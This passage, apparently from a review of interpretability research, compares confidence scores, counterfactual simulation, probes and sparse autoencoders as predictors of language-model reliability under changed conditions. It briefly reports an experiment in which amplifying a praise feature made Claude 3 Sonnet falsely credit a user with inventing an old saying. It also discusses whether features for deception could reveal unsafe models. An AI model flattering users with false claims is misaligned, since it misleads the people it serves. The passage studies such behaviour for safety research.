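| Price within a range | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.856 |
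| Country of a city | Prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city | Examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Extra option claiming that A is correct | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter instruction | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation had the largest advantage where researchers understood the task's mechanism well, as with the names. For the exam questions, they knew only the steps that all multiple-choice questions share, not how the model works out an answer in law or algebra. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 of the confidence scores. Its advantage on reworded Harry Potter questions was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On longer Harry Potter passages, one version of the confidence score reached 0.931, while a version of counterfactual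 simulation scored 0.860.

In another test, Huang and colleagues asked the model for a city's country after giving it two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best score for confidence fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931. Confidence became less reliable when the model made more mistakes, which is when a warning signal is most useful.

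They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on familiar examples to predict from the network's internal signals whether an answer was correct. A probe of the signals at the end of the prompt scored 0.822 on familiar names and 0.607 on Chinese names. The score of a probe of the signals that carried the causal variable fell less, from 0.914 to 0.806.

Counterfactual simulation requires researchers to know the mechanism beforehand and run the model many times for each answer. It also requires the new input, so it can flag a particular answer as unreliable but can't predict which kinds of input will produce unreliable answers. In principle, it could also miss a confident error. If the model associates a city with the wrong country, copying that association into other prompts could consistently produce the wrong country, so the answer would look reliable.

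There is little evidence from larger models. On the city task, Huang and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model, but only on familiar prompts. The better version of counterfactual simulation scored 0.877, while confidence scored at most 0.649. They did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it needed too much computing power. Confidence did much better on that model, scoring up to 0.898, so counterfactual simulation might have a smaller advantage there.

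### Do the signals have to be causes?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only signals the model actually uses can reliably indicate how it will behave. Li and colleagues reject this as a general requirement. They compare their work to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers through correlations alone. They add that experiments aren't automatically safer, because editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes.

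Part of the disagreement comes from predicting different things. A pattern can be used to sort networks by the rule they follow if it usually accompanies that rule, even if it is a by-product. But that link has to be established first, and Li and colleagues could check it only because they had hundreds of networks whose behaviour on the test strings they could measure. A company with one large model has no such population. Huang and colleagues sort the answers of one model, so they need a signal that still tracks correctness when the currency or the names change. A signal that only happened to accompany correct answers under the old conditions can easily fail under the new ones.

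The results conflict more directly on whether a causal role found on familiar inputs carries over to new ones. It hardly did in Li and colleagues' parentheses task, where the correlation was 0.24, but it often carried over well in Huang and colleagues' tasks. The kinds of change probably explain much of this difference. Huang and colleagues chose changes that leave the task the same, such as switching a price from dollars to pounds when the task is to check whether it lies within a range. Li and colleagues chose strings for which two previously equivalent rules give opposite answers. Causal tests on familiar inputs therefore seem most trustworthy when the old mechanism still suits the new conditions, which someone has to judge.

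Even in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, a signal's causal role wasn't enough to make it a good predictor. Some signals in the early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these signals easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Splitting signals into features

Both studies began with a guess about the mechanism, and the inductive bias probe also needs a hypothesis before it can start. For a large language model, researchers often don't know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the relevant concepts automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the original signals from the list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so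 only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one concept that a person can name.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average word or word fragment. Some features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, and excessive praise. When they set the praise feature to five times its usual maximum, the model congratulated a user for inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses", instead of pointing out that the saying is old, as it normally did.

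Templeton and colleagues hope that such features could one day show whether a model that appears safe in training will be safe in use. They point out that this requires the features to keep their meaning under new conditions, and they report two encouraging signs. First, the autoencoder was trained only on signals from text, but many features responded sensibly to pictures. The feature for insecure code, for instance, responded to images of people bypassing security measures. Second, features often responded both to general discussion of a concept and to specific examples of it, so an autoencoder trained on discussions of a danger might detect an instance that was not in its training data.

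Templeton and colleagues caution against inferring too much from this. A feature for deception shows that a model represents deception, which it needs to do to understand a novel, but it does not show that the model deceives anyone. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the model's signals unexplained. The researchers also think they may have found only a small fraction of the model's features, and they cannot tell when the list is complete. Finding no dangerous assumption in the list is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. They did not show that any of the features is useful for safety in practice.

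### Features under changed conditions

Later studies tested whether features help when conditions change. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline ran on a front page. Some probes used the original signals of the language model Gemma-2-9B, and others used a few features. The researchers expected the features to help because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn a shortcut.

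For eight of the questions, the researchers changed the test data by translating the text, altering names, replacing historical figures with cartoon characters or using especially difficult examples. The probes based on features often did worse than ordinary ones, and they also brought no consistent benefit when data was scarce or labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results kept disappearing once the features were compared with a strong enough alternative.

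The features made some of the shortcuts legible. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments, which have no obvious connection to living rooms. A language model ranked the features by relevance, based on their written descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the score on translated sentences by 0.024, and doing the same for a question about logical relations raised the score by 0.052. For a third question, whether a historical figure was a politician, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Discarding suspicious features can therefore help, but the gains in the other two cases were small.

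Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Under new conditions, probes based on features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which take little compute and worked very well. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

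In the discussion of the post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment shows. He argued that even a perfect list of features might not produce better probes, because there was little reason to expect a classifier to generalise better just because it uses few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and exclude those that should be irrelevant, as Kantamneni and colleagues did on a small scale with a language model as the judge. One of the experiment's researchers replied that a large gap suggests the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

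Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that a feature might represent the model's own idea of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the test data. Such a feature would classify requests less accurately but might better predict which ones the model refuses. Neither study tested this. Both measured how well features classify text, which is only indirect evidence of how well they predict what a model will do.

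The linear probes are useful in practice, but they don't make a model's assumptions legible. Marks argues that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody examines what it has learned. The probe is also a fitted model, so its users have to assume that whatever it relies on will be present in new requests.

### When an interpretation is itself an extrapolation

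Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations could be a valuable way to evaluate models if they meet three scientific standards. An interpretation should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism. It should also predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Lee, Liu and colleagues rate four common kinds of method.

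| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their answers on concepts chosen by experts, such as particular signs of arthritis in an X-ray. None of the four methods meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the one for attention seems too harsh, since attention patterns did predict behaviour on unseen strings of parentheses.

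Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a translation model. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit the training data, and ablating the neuron on those data can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to test the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another profession.

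The interpretation is therefore underspecified in the same way as the model. Lee and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that a feature associated with refusing requests in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. A researcher who names a feature based on familiar inputs is extrapolating when they apply that name to unfamiliar ones.

Lee and colleagues think interpretations could still help by suggesting which conditions to test. If a model's internal signals for profession and gender overlap, a tester could write sentences about female doctors even if none appear in the training data and nobody has yet complained of bias. This would ease the main limitation of behavioural tests. Lee and colleagues report no experiment of their own to test this proposal, but Li and colleagues cite a similar case. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model performs a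 counting task, used its attention patterns to propose a specific way it could fail, and constructed a "visual illusion" to test the prediction.
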